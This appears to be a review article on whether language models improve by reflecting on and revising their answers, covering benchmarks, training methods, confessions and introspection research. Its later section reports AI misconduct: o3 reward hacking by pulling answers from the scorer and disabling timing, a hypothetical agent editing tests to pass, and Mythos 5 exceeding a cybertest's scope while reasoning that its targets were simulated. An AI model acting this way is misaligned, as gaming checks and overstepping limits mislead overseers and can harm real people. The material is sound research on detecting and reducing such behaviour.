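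*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found much the same for small models writing code. Reflection scored 6.1 points below blind resampling in the smallest model and matched it in a 7-billion-parameter model while using 2.5 times as many output tokens. Models that saw their own earlier program tended to write nearly the same one again. Reflection weakened this tendency but didn't remove it.

Larger models may benefit more from seeing a failed answer. In *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a program told the model when its answer to a GSM8K problem was wrong and included that answer in the next prompt. With a budget of two attempts per problem, Llama-3.3-70B solved 78.9% this way, compared with 49.6% for a baseline without reflection. Llama-3.1-8B solved 63.6%, slightly below its baseline of 66.7%. But both models solved at least 97% without reflection when the attempts were divided better among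 the problems.

### Between SAT and guesswork

The 23 kinds of task in BBEH give a finer view of which properties matter. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each one from 1 to 100 for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it takes. They then compared the ratings with the average gain from revision. The rank correlation was 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning. (A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.)

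The correlations fit the idea that checking matters, but they leave a lot unexplained. Logic puzzles about who lives in which house gained most, 16.2 points, although the judges rated them fairly hard to verify. The task they rated easiest to verify, finding the first mistake in a worked solution to a bracket-matching puzzle, gained only 3.1. Recommending films, which scored low on both properties, lost 4.3. The link was weaker for individual models, and verifiability was significantly related to the gain in only three of the five. The two judges agreed closely, but nobody checked their ratings against how accurately the models verified answers.

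In the word games, models respond differently when invited to revise. In this version of Codenames, the model sees three target words and three decoys and gives a one-word clue to lead a guesser to the targets. One set of targets was "singer", "tattoo" and "long", with "whiteboard", "rope" and "sole" as decoys. The guesser gains a point for each target and loses one for each decoy. A reviewing prompt asked whether the clue covered all the targets and whether it might suggest a decoy.

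Haiku changed 98.7% of its clues after this review, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Almost any clue carries some risk of suggesting a decoy, so a model that looks for a risk can nearly always find one. Frequent revision wasn't always harmful, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and improved.

At the other extreme, Mistral's revision rate in Wordle was 0.0%, but its score still fell from 1.8 to 0.3. Since Mistral practically never changed a guess, the difference must be variation between runs, which is a reason to give little weight to the small changes elsewhere in the word games.

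### Rules that are hard to check

Explicit rules don't always make a task verifiable. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) asked eight models to supply questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of trick questions. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

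Each new question had to be clear, have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, need only simple maths, and not copy a published test question. In half the sessions the models invented four questions, and in the other half they looked for four existing trick questions from outside the test. A question failed if any of the three language models judging it found a violation. The model then wrote advice to itself about its failures and tried to replace the failed questions. This wasn't intrinsic self-correction, because the model knew which questions had failed. Its score also couldn't fall, because it kept the valid ones.

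| | Valid questions at first (of 4) | Valid after reflection (of 4) | Share of replacements that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing questions | 0.69 | 1.12 | 13% |
| Finding existing questions | 1.16 | 2.41 | 44% |
| Both | 0.92 | 1.76 | 27% |

The last column is calculated from the pass rates. The average gain was a little under one question per set of four. For invented questions, the replacements were valid less often than the first attempts (13% against 17%), so there's no sign that reflection made the models better at the task. For existing questions, the replacements did better than the first attempts (44% against 29%). Weatherhead and colleagues attribute the gains largely to having a second attempt, which fits the results for invented questions better than those for existing ones.

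They also compared reflection with a plain request to replace the failed questions. Two of the three kinds of self-written advice did no better than the plain request. The third, an explanation of the failure, did better overall, but the difference was significant for only two of the eight models.

When a replacement failed, it broke the same rule as before 85.4% of the time. A few violations were so common that random draws from the same mix of failures would have matched 74.7% of the time, so the excess of 10.7 points is the better measure of how much the models tended to repeat a mistake. The paper also reports smaller gains for reasoning models than for the others, but its averages for each model don't support that, since both groups gained about 0.86 questions.

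Knowing a rule wasn't enough when a model wrongly believed its answer complied. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in area every day, reasoning that it was widely shared but not part of the test. The riddle is one of the test's original questions. After reflecting, o4-mini gave the same justification and chose it again.

In SAT, the prompt contains everything needed for the check. Here, the model had to recall which questions psychologists had already published, and it could misremember as easily during the check as it had the first time. Other rules called for judgement, and two graduate students who marked a sample of the questions agreed only moderately before discussing them (a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

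A failed check was also less useful for repairing riddles than for repairing SAT solutions. An unsatisfied SAT clause narrows the error to a few variables, and changing one may be enough. But a copied riddle usually needs a new idea, and knowing that it breaks the rule against copying doesn't help the model find one.

### When an agent already checks its work

Reflection can also be redundant. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 as a coding agent to set up 110 simulations of fluids and gases in the program OpenFOAM. A simulation counted as correct only if its results were close enough to a reference. The agent got 106 right both with and without an instruction to reflect on the files before running the program.

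Shi and Zhang conclude that the agent already did whatever useful reflection the instruction was meant to produce. This is likely, because the standard prompt already required several specific checks. The agent had to compare the mesh size, boundary conditions and other features of the request with those of a similar tutorial case, and confirm that every named boundary appeared in every file that needed it. Many of these checks have a definite answer, as SAT clauses do. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding a general instruction to reflect to a detailed checklist, and did not compare reflection with no reflection.

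There were also only four failures left to fix. Each setup ran once, and equal totals don't mean that the same simulations succeeded. The agent could also read error messages and try again, which probably caught many mistakes that a reflection might have caught earlier. Access to information made a clearer difference, as the agent got 89 simulations right without the tutorials.

### Choosing when to revise

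If reflection helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could try to predict which. Zhang examined this for 29 open models on three tests: BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

Some of the largest changes may have little to do with correcting errors. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, but three other models scored exactly 84.77% on their first attempt, which suggests that they gave the same answer, presumably "no", to every question. The review prompt included an instruction not to accept a claim that the premises didn't justify, so Qwen may have improved just by answering "no" more often. Devstral-2 fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. That is far below chance for yes-or-no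 questions, and unreadable answers counted as wrong, so a formatting problem is a likely cause.

Zhang tested five instructions on the same first answers to BoolQ questions from 11 models. The instructions ranged from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to change it. All five wordings lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. Pushing harder for a change made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

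Zhang then trained small classifiers to decide whether to ask for a revision, based on features of the first answer such as the model's confidence and whether the format was valid.

| | Keep every answer | Revise every answer | Let the classifier decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

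For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier made a harmful procedure useful. For Llama, almost all of the gain came from revision itself. For Qwen3-Coder, the classifier eliminated the gain by blocking the revisions that would have helped.

Zhang also had a program choose among the three policies for each model and test. The chosen policy did worse than keeping every first answer in 10 of the 82 cases. The successes are provisional because, for some of the older results, Zhang couldn't confirm that the classifier was trained and tested on separate questions. The method also needs questions with known answers for each new model and task, so deciding whether to revise requires outside information, although the revision itself doesn't.

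## What makes reflections specific: outside feedback and training

Outside information can show what is wrong with an answer, not just that it needs revising. A failed software test, for example, often shows which input caused the failure and what the program did with it, so the model has a particular fault to explain in its reflection.

### From an error message to a repair

Suppose a model writes a function to find the median of a list by sorting it and returning the middle item. The model rereads its code and writes that the logic looks correct, which is true for lists of odd length. A test then runs the function on 1, 2, 3, 4 and prints "expected 2.5, got 3".

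The message gives the model a failing input, the wrong result and the right one. The model still has to work out the cause, which is that a list of four has no single middle item and the function took the upper of the two middle ones. The repair is to average the two middle numbers when the length is even. Running all the tests again shows whether the repair worked and whether it broke the function for odd-length lists.

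If the feedback had been only the word "wrong", the model would have had to find the failing case itself. Even the full message doesn't guarantee a good fix, because the model could pass the test by adding a special rule for that one list.

Reinforcement learning usually reduces a whole run to a score, which discards details such as compiler errors. *GEPA* (2025) describes a method in which a model reads a record of the run, including the reasoning, tool calls and any error messages, and uses it to rewrite the system's prompt. An evolutionary search repeats this with new runs. The reflection therefore changes the instructions for later tasks instead of the answer to the current one.

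Such lessons can become too specific. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used GEPA to improve an agent's prompt on command-line tasks, with GPT-5.5 proposing the changes. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first phase and 195 after the second, mostly through named lessons about individual tasks. The lessons from the first phase transferred badly to the second, apparently because they contained details of the tasks that produced them.

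### When feedback doesn't help

Feedback has to concern the actual fault. Huang compared reflections that followed the model's own verbal critique with ones that followed a critique from a rule-based program. Accuracy with the model's own critique was 19.3% on Llama-3.3-70B and 21.7% on Qwen2.5-72B, and with the program's critique it was 19.6% and 20.9%. Huang concludes that telling these models what is wrong doesn't enable them to find the right answer. However, the program checked the format of the output, so its critique couldn't have identified a misread table or a bad deduction.

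Telling a model only that its answer is wrong doesn't reliably make its written reflection useful either. In *ReflectEvo*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) used an answer key to tell four models, none of them trained to reflect, which of their answers were wrong. The models then tried again directly or wrote a reflection first. Across 16 combinations of model and test, reflecting first did better in seven, worse in eight and equally well in one. The biggest difference was on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, where a large Llama model scored 64.4% when it retried directly and 56.8% when it reflected first.

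### Checks that replace self-judgement

The most successful version of ReFlect, the system Huang built after the pilot study, starts with a Python program that checks each problem for features such as tables, action verbs or inference rules. The program uses these features to route the problem to one of seven tools.

For competition maths and questions about company accounts, the model writes three Python programs, and the system runs them and takes the most common result. For household plans, the model proposes five sequences of actions, and a 212-line program checks whether each action is possible at that point. For software bugs, a validator checks whether the output is formatted as a patch, and the model is prompted to try again if it isn't.

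The table shows average scores over five domains, leaving out software. The last column is calculated from the scores on ALFRED, the household planning tasks.

| | Direct answer | ReFlect | Gain (points) | Part of the gain from ALFRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.5% | 48.0% | 22.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.1% | 41.3% | 15.2 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.3% | 42.3% | 11.0 | 6.7 |
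| Qwen2.5-72B | 35.2% | 41.8% | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 46.5% | 15.5 | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.1% | 56.4% | 29.3 | 9.4 |

Qwen's whole gain came from the ALFRED tool, since its scores in the other four domains fell slightly on balance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more from logical deduction, where its score rose from 34% to 96%, and from competition maths, where it rose from 10% to 46%. When the average includes software, the two tools that Huang wrote specifically for ALFRED and SWE-bench account for more than half of every model's gain.

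The software score rose from 0% to between 82% and 87%. A patch earns full marks if it has the right format, changes a code file and adds Python lines that a parser accepts. Huang never ran the patches, so the score doesn't measure whether they fixed bugs, and a patch that only added a comment could score 100%.

One maths problem shows why even the real gains aren't evidence of better reflection. The task is to count the different numerators that appear when every repeating decimal with a four-digit pattern is written as a reduced fraction, and to give the last three digits of that count. Qwen answered 0 both directly and with Self-Refine, because its formula missed some numerators. Under ReFlect, it wrote three programs to go through all the cases. Two printed 392, the right answer, and one printed 776 because of a bug. 392 won the majority vote, but the model never found the flaw in its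 formula or the bug in its third program.

Huang also reports that ReFlect "rescued" 25.1% of the problems that direct answers got wrong and "broke" 7.5% of those they got right. ReFlect solved each problem from scratch without seeing the direct answer, so these are not rates of repair and harm. The count also includes software patches that now passed the format check. These made up 15 of the 28 problems that went from failing on most models to succeeding on nearly all.

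### Rewarding the attempt after a reflection

Training can reward a model for what happens after it reflects. But if the model answers twice and training rewards a correct final answer, the model can do well by improving its first answer and then repeating it. Kumar and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that models could learn to make no real change on the second attempt.

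Their method, SCoRe, first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would write. It then trains both, with a bonus for improvement. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward has the form

$$R = s_2 + \alpha\,(s_2 - s_1)$$

The model receives a reward of $1+\alpha$ for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for keeping a wrong one, and $-\alpha$ for changing a right answer to a wrong one. It therefore gets no reward for approving a wrong answer, and a larger reward for correcting one than for being right from the start.

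Li and colleagues applied the same idea to written reflections. They had small models write several reflections on each wrong answer and revise the answer after each one. Only 13.9% of the revisions were right. The researchers then trained the models in four ways:

- imitating the successful reflections and revisions together (one stage)
- imitating them separately (two stages)
- preferring a reflection that led to a right answer over one that led to a wrong answer
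- preferring whichever of two successful reflections GPT-4o judged better

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. An untrained copy of the model wrote all the first answers, so every gain after the first row comes from revising them. Only answers marked wrong against an answer key were revised.

| | LogiQA | MATH | MBPP (programming) | BIG-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 30.2% | 14.4% | 28.4% | 38.2% |
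| Retry without reflection | 38.8% | 15.0% | 44.0% | 52.4% |
| Untrained reflection | 36.2% | 16.0% | 45.8% | 51.0% |
| Imitation, one stage | 43.8% | 23.6% | 29.6% | 71.2% |
| Imitation, two stages | 49.4% | 14.5% | 42.4% | 45.4% |
| Preference by outcome | 41.8% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 63.0% |
| Preference by GPT-4o | 39.2% | 14.8% | 47.4% | 59.6% |

The imitation methods produced the largest gains but also some large losses. They may also have taught the model to solve the problems rather than to reflect on its mistakes. Training on answers without reflections raised first-try accuracy to 46.6% on LogiQA and 61.6% on BIG-bench.

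Preference by outcome is better evidence about reflection, because it trained only the reflections. It beat a plain retry on all four tests, though by just 0.2 points on MATH. It also beat GPT-4o's preferences on all four, which suggests that the result of the next attempt is a better guide to a reflection's value than another model's opinion. (GPT-4o's choices were harder to learn from, however, since both reflections in each pair had already worked.)

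The LogiQA scores are less impressive than they look, because none of the four methods reached the roughly 53% expected from ruling out the wrong answer and guessing among the other three options.

Li and colleagues also tested the methods without the answer key, letting the untrained model decide which answers to revise. On LogiQA, the accuracy of one-stage imitation fell from 43.8% to 32.8%, losing most of its gain. The other three methods changed by 1.4 points or less. But only 30% of the first answers were correct, so there were few that a mistaken revision could make wrong.

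### Whether the content of a reflection matters

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO*, train a model to work as though it had already read a reflection. The model attempts a problem, learns whether it succeeded, and writes a note of two to five points about what went wrong and what to do. It then solves the problem again without the note. For each token in the new solution, the method compares how likely the same model finds it with and without the note:

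$$r_t = \log \pi(a_t \mid p, x, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $p$ the note, $a_t$ the token and $a_{<t}$ the text before it. If the note raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If the note makes no difference, the reward is zero, so the model learns almost nothing from a boilerplate note.

This reward measures agreement with the note, not whether the new solution is right, so a specific but mistaken note could teach the wrong thing. However, removing the 8% of notes rated lowest in quality raised the AIME 2024 score only from 73.3% to 73.6%.

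Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the notes mattered by training Qwen3-8B with several substitutes for them. After training, they scored the model on solving problems without a note.

| Note used in training | AIME 2024 | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| The model's note on the same problem | 73.3% | 64.7% |
| A generic note about checking the work | 67.8% | 57.2% |
| Only whether the last attempt was right | 67.2% | 56.8% |
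| A note on a different problem | 66.5% | 55.8% |
| The right note with its words shuffled | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| No note | 65.8% | 54.2% |

Notes on other problems were nearly the same length as the matching ones but helped hardly more than no note at all. So neither extra text nor general advice to be careful can explain the gain from matching notes. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the seven-point gap there amounts to about two problems per run, but WebShop's shopping tasks show the same pattern.

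The test shows that the content must fit the problem, but not that diagnosing the mistake is what helps. In one example, the problem asks for the area of a triangle, and the matching note gives the base, the height and the finished calculation. That note may help because it supplies the solution. A fairer test of diagnosis would compare it with a note that gives the solution without mentioning the error.

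The scores in the table are all for first answers, and there is less evidence on how well the model corrects its errors. Three rounds of self-refinement raised the trained model's score on AIME 2024 from 73.3% to 78.5%. Each round added 1.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues don't report how many right answers the model changed to wrong ones. On 50 problems where the first attempt was wrong, human annotators found that 52% to 58% were corrected after a reflection, but there was no comparison with retrying without one.

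The annotators also rated 68% to 74% of 100 notes "effective", which required a diagnosis specific to the problem. By comparison, 8% of blocks in the ReFlect pilot were substantive. The models and tasks differ, but so does the timing, since these notes were written after a finished attempt with a known result. Of the notes that failed, 42% contained only generic advice, such as to check the arithmetic carefully.

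### Continuing from a failed attempt

In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Pi and colleagues (2026) collect a model's failed solutions to maths problems, cut each one off halfway, and have the model continue from there five times. They then fine-tune the model on the continuations that reach the right answer. Training ignores the first half of each solution, so the model doesn't learn to imitate its own mistakes. The method uses no written critique or reinforcement learning.

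A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 30.0% to 37.5%. It reached 34.7% when trained instead on the same number of ordinary correct solutions. These are also gains in first answers, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the model could repair a known wrong answer.

The difference may not come from learning to recover. Nobody checked whether the error was in the first half of the failed solution. If it came later, the model just learned to continue correct work. The recovery data also contain only problems that the model had failed at least once, while the ordinary correct solutions include many to easier problems, so training on harder problems could explain some of the advantage.

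Chen and colleagues argue that their method keeps improving with more data while ordinary training stalls. On AIME 2025, accuracy with ordinary training fell from 35.3% to 30.0% as the data grew from 8,000 to 10,000 solutions. Their method reached 43.3% with 10,000 solutions when these included a second round of data, made from problems where the first attempt at recovery had failed. With first-round data alone, their method also got worse, falling from 40.0% to 33.3%.

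The evidence for self-correction here is a count of phrases. On AIME 2024, the trained model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 60 and 29 times for the model trained on correct solutions. The count doesn't show whether the model had actually been wrong, or whether what it wrote next was correct.

### Rewarding the quality of a reflection

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, try to reward good reflections directly. In the first stage, a model critiques its own solutions, and the researchers fine-tune it on the critiques that end in the right answer. In the second, they use reinforcement learning with a reward that includes a 0-to-10 score for the reflection, given by a judge model such as GPT-4o. The score depends on whether the reflection judges the solution accurately, identifies specifically where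 the error is and proposes a workable correction. A reflection that approves a wrong step or rejects a right one must score 2 or less.

A 7-billion-parameter model's average first-answer accuracy on four tests rose from 58.5% to 61.7% after the first stage and 65.1% after the second. Wang and colleagues also report a higher "effective reflection ratio", but this is another count of phrases. It is the share of reflective keywords that appear in responses with right answers. If every response contained the same number of keywords, the ratio would equal the model's accuracy, so it can rise even when the reflections do nothing.

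They also tested directly whether their model could correct errors by having it review and revise another model's answers to the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Seven of those answers were initially correct. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers repaired (of 23) | Right answers spoiled (of 7) | Right after review (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 6 |
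| After critique training | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 9 | 1 | 15 |

The improvement is large, even for such a small test, but it doesn't show that the model can correct its own errors, because it was reviewing another model's answers. It was also a much better solver than that model. Before training, it solved 55.6% of these problems on its own, but only 20% of the answers were right after its review, so seeing the other model's answer seems to have made it less accurate. After training, it reached 50% as a reviewer and 63.1% alone, so it still did better when it solved the problems itself.

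## When models reflect on their own conduct

A model can use methods its user would reject to produce a result that looks right. Suppose a coding agent can't get its program to pass a test, so it edits the test. The developer then asks the agent whether it acted as intended.

The agent could base its reply on the log, which contains the edit. It could also draw on general knowledge of what people approve of, and write that it always respects the purpose of a test. It would write the same thing if it had never touched the test, so this reply is boilerplate, like "no contradictions, on track". Or the agent might have some access to the internal computations that led to the edit, which aren't in the log.

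### Correct judgements that don't change behavior

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes programming tasks on which OpenAI's o3 cheated to get a high score. For one task, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. o3's code searched the running scoring program for the correct answer and returned it. It also disabled a step that the timing depended on, so the code seemed to finish almost instantly.

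METR then asked o3 whether this plan fit what the user wanted, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. A general statement of good values wouldn't have been enough to answer this, because o3 had to apply those values to this particular plan. But it didn't need access to its internal states, because it could read the plan.

On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged its cheating to be what the user wanted, so it wasn't answering "no" to everything. But METR doesn't report how often o3 said "no" about honest plans, and that rate has to be compared with the rate for cheating to tell whether o3's verdicts were informative.

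o3's ability to recognize cheating did little to prevent it. METR added different instructions to the prompt for another task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledges that o3 could probably tell this scenario was contrived and might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

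A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

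Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. During the task, it often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

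The reasoning about simulated targets was specific to the situation, unlike boilerplate, but it had the same effect as approval because the model carried on. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make models harder to monitor. The direct question may also have prompted the more cautious answer by raising the subject of harm, which the model might not have considered carefully while pursuing its goal.

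### Reflection as a safety filter

A correct verdict is more useful when it leads to action. In *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could withdraw unsuitable responses after reviewing them. They collected 445 offensive French sentences that three models had all translated instead of refusing, and 482 harmless ones that all three had translated. The models then reviewed the translations.

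The paper also covers responses with needlessly gendered pronouns and responses that favored one US political party. The table shows its headline results.

| Unwanted feature | Unwanted responses removed | Acceptable responses kept |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive content | 75.8% | 97.8% |
| Gender bias | 77% | 94.3% |
| Partisan leaning | 100% | 87.7% |

The offensive-content result comes from GPT-4o-mini, the best of the three models. It blocked about 337 of the 445 offensive translations, along with about 11 of the 482 harmless ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash blocked only 36.3% of the offensive translations, and Llama 3.2-3B blocked harmless ones without becoming much safer.

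Blocking 2.2% of harmless translations matters more when offensive sentences are rarer than in this test, where they made up almost half. If only 1% of 10,000 translations were offensive, the same rates would block 76 offensive ones and about 218 harmless ones. The error rate could be even higher for harmless requests that look offensive, because the test included only harmless sentences that all three models had been willing to translate.

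Liu and colleagues also asked the models to screen the French sentences without reviewing a translation. GPT-4o-mini caught about as many offensive sentences this way, but it kept only 82.9% of the harmless ones. Reflection therefore helped it mainly by reducing false alarms. This advantage may come from having the sentence in two languages rather than from the model reviewing its own work. Gemini did better without reflection. GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy after reflection ranged from 63.1% to 86.8%, depending on the prompt's wording.

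In the same study, reflection did little to improve reasoning. On GSM8K, models that changed many of their wrong answers also tended to change many of their right ones. When reviewing a maths answer, a model has to repeat a judgement it has already made. When translating offensive text, it had only been asked to translate the words, so a review prompt could direct it to a visible problem that it could recognize but hadn't been asked about.

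### Training models to confess

Ordinary training can reward a model for hiding a shortcut, because admitting it may lower the model's score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that incentive. After the model answers, a system message is used to prompt a second output, called a confession. In it, the model must list the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and report any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

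During training, a separate model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so an admission can't reduce the model's reward.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, but the first three sentences, labeled 12, 18 and 12, contain 11, 19 and 20 words. In its confession, the model reported that it hadn't followed the rule and that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words.

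OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that the model concealed or missed depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 8.8% if it broke them in half the cases and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. The lower figure is probably closer because the tests were meant to provoke violations, but confirming this requires the violation rate. The 4.4% also excludes cases where the model confessed to violations it hadn't committed.

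OpenAI then trained a model using a weak judge, which the model could fool, to score both its main answers and its confessions. During training, the weak judge's scores for the main answers rose while a stronger judge's scores fell. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is easier than inventing a coherent false account. However, if a model confessed to everything, its confessions would also become more accurate as its main answers got worse, so the trend is hard to interpret without knowing the rate of false confessions.

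When models failed to confess, it was usually because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. An incentive to be honest can't fix this, since a model can't report an error it hasn't detected. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it.

In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, the rate of undetected successful attacks fell from 56% to 6%. The researchers had instructed the agents to misbehave during training, but the agents also went on to report misbehavior that nobody had instructed.

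### Predicting one's own behavior

A model that confesses can reread what it did, but in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models about behavior they couldn't reread. In one task, they sampled several answers to a prompt and to an edited version of it, and checked whether the most common answer changed. Separately, they showed the model both prompts and asked whether the edit would change its answer.

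One edit added a short misleading statement to a GSM8K problem whose answer was 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Both models wrongly predicted that the edit wouldn't change their answer. One would expect that prediction to hold for a careful solver.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake when asked how likely its code for a small programming task was to use any of Python's common built-in functions. It estimated 92% because calling `max()` was the standard approach, but only one of its five sampled programs used any of the functions. The model had described how programmers usually write such code instead of predicting what it would write. Five programs are a small sample, but if the true rate were 92%, only about one in 5,000 such samples would have one or no programs using the functions.

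Zeng and colleagues scored each model against a simple rule that knew only how often each outcome occurred overall:

$$\text{skill} = \text{model's score} - \text{simple rule's score}$$

If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can score 0.95 by always predicting no change, but its skill is zero. A high approval rate needs the same correction. The benchmark covered nine kinds of question and 18 models. Current models had a little skill, and stronger models weren't consistently better at predicting themselves.

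Zeng and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to reward accurate predictions. They drew on about 100 datasets, had another model propose edits, and tested each edit on the model being trained to measure its actual effect. Predictions improved overall in three families of open models, and improved somewhat on kinds of questions left out of training. From experiments across models, the researchers concluded that the models had become better at predicting their own behavior but had not necessarily gained special access to its causes.

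Current models also seem to estimate their own abilities poorly. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 2026) reports quick tests in which Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their general capability. The estimates barely changed when the models could search the web and test themselves with code. Variengien suggests that models may base their self-descriptions more on text about earlier models than on their own behavior.

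### Access to internal states

A model might do better if it could observe its own computations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model must have *privileged access*, meaning that its report depends on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone. It must also perform *second-order computation*, meaning that it represents something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". An alarm that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number was too high could be accurate without meeting the second condition.

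They applied these conditions to two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers divide sentences into groups according to a model's activations, and the model has to learn from examples which group a new sentence belongs to. Models can do this, but Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input did at least as well. When they made the groups unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group.

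In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the internal pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and tested whether the model could detect the change. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes detected it and could name the concept, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

In that design, a model could succeed just by noticing that something was unusual. So Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The result may not apply to the Claude models, whose activations outside researchers can't alter.

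Other findings are more favorable to introspection. Kulveit (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model denied an injection in its written reply while its internal layers showed clear signs of detecting it. Adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while increasing false alarms by only 0.6%. A written denial may therefore omit something the model has detected. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that frontier models have privileged access to how they tend to respond. But Singh and colleagues point out, about earlier evidence of this kind, that a model can predict its own response by simulating it, without monitoring its internal states.

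In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the injection experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. The most promising candidates are closed models, so Shiller thinks the companies that own them need to show that these models are different.

This uncertainty matters little when the fault is in the text itself. Anyone, including the model that wrote the letter, can count its words and see that the labels are wrong. Models also did well when they graded their own software fixes in a new conversation, where they had only the text to go on.

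A model's account of its motives is harder to check than its account of what it did. Before writing the letter, the model had noted in its chain of thought that it should approximate the word counts and might not get them exactly right. This suggests that it had reason to doubt the labels, but doesn't show whether it meant to mislead the user. A developer can use the log to check a model's answer about which tests it changed, but may not be able to confirm its explanation of why it changed them.
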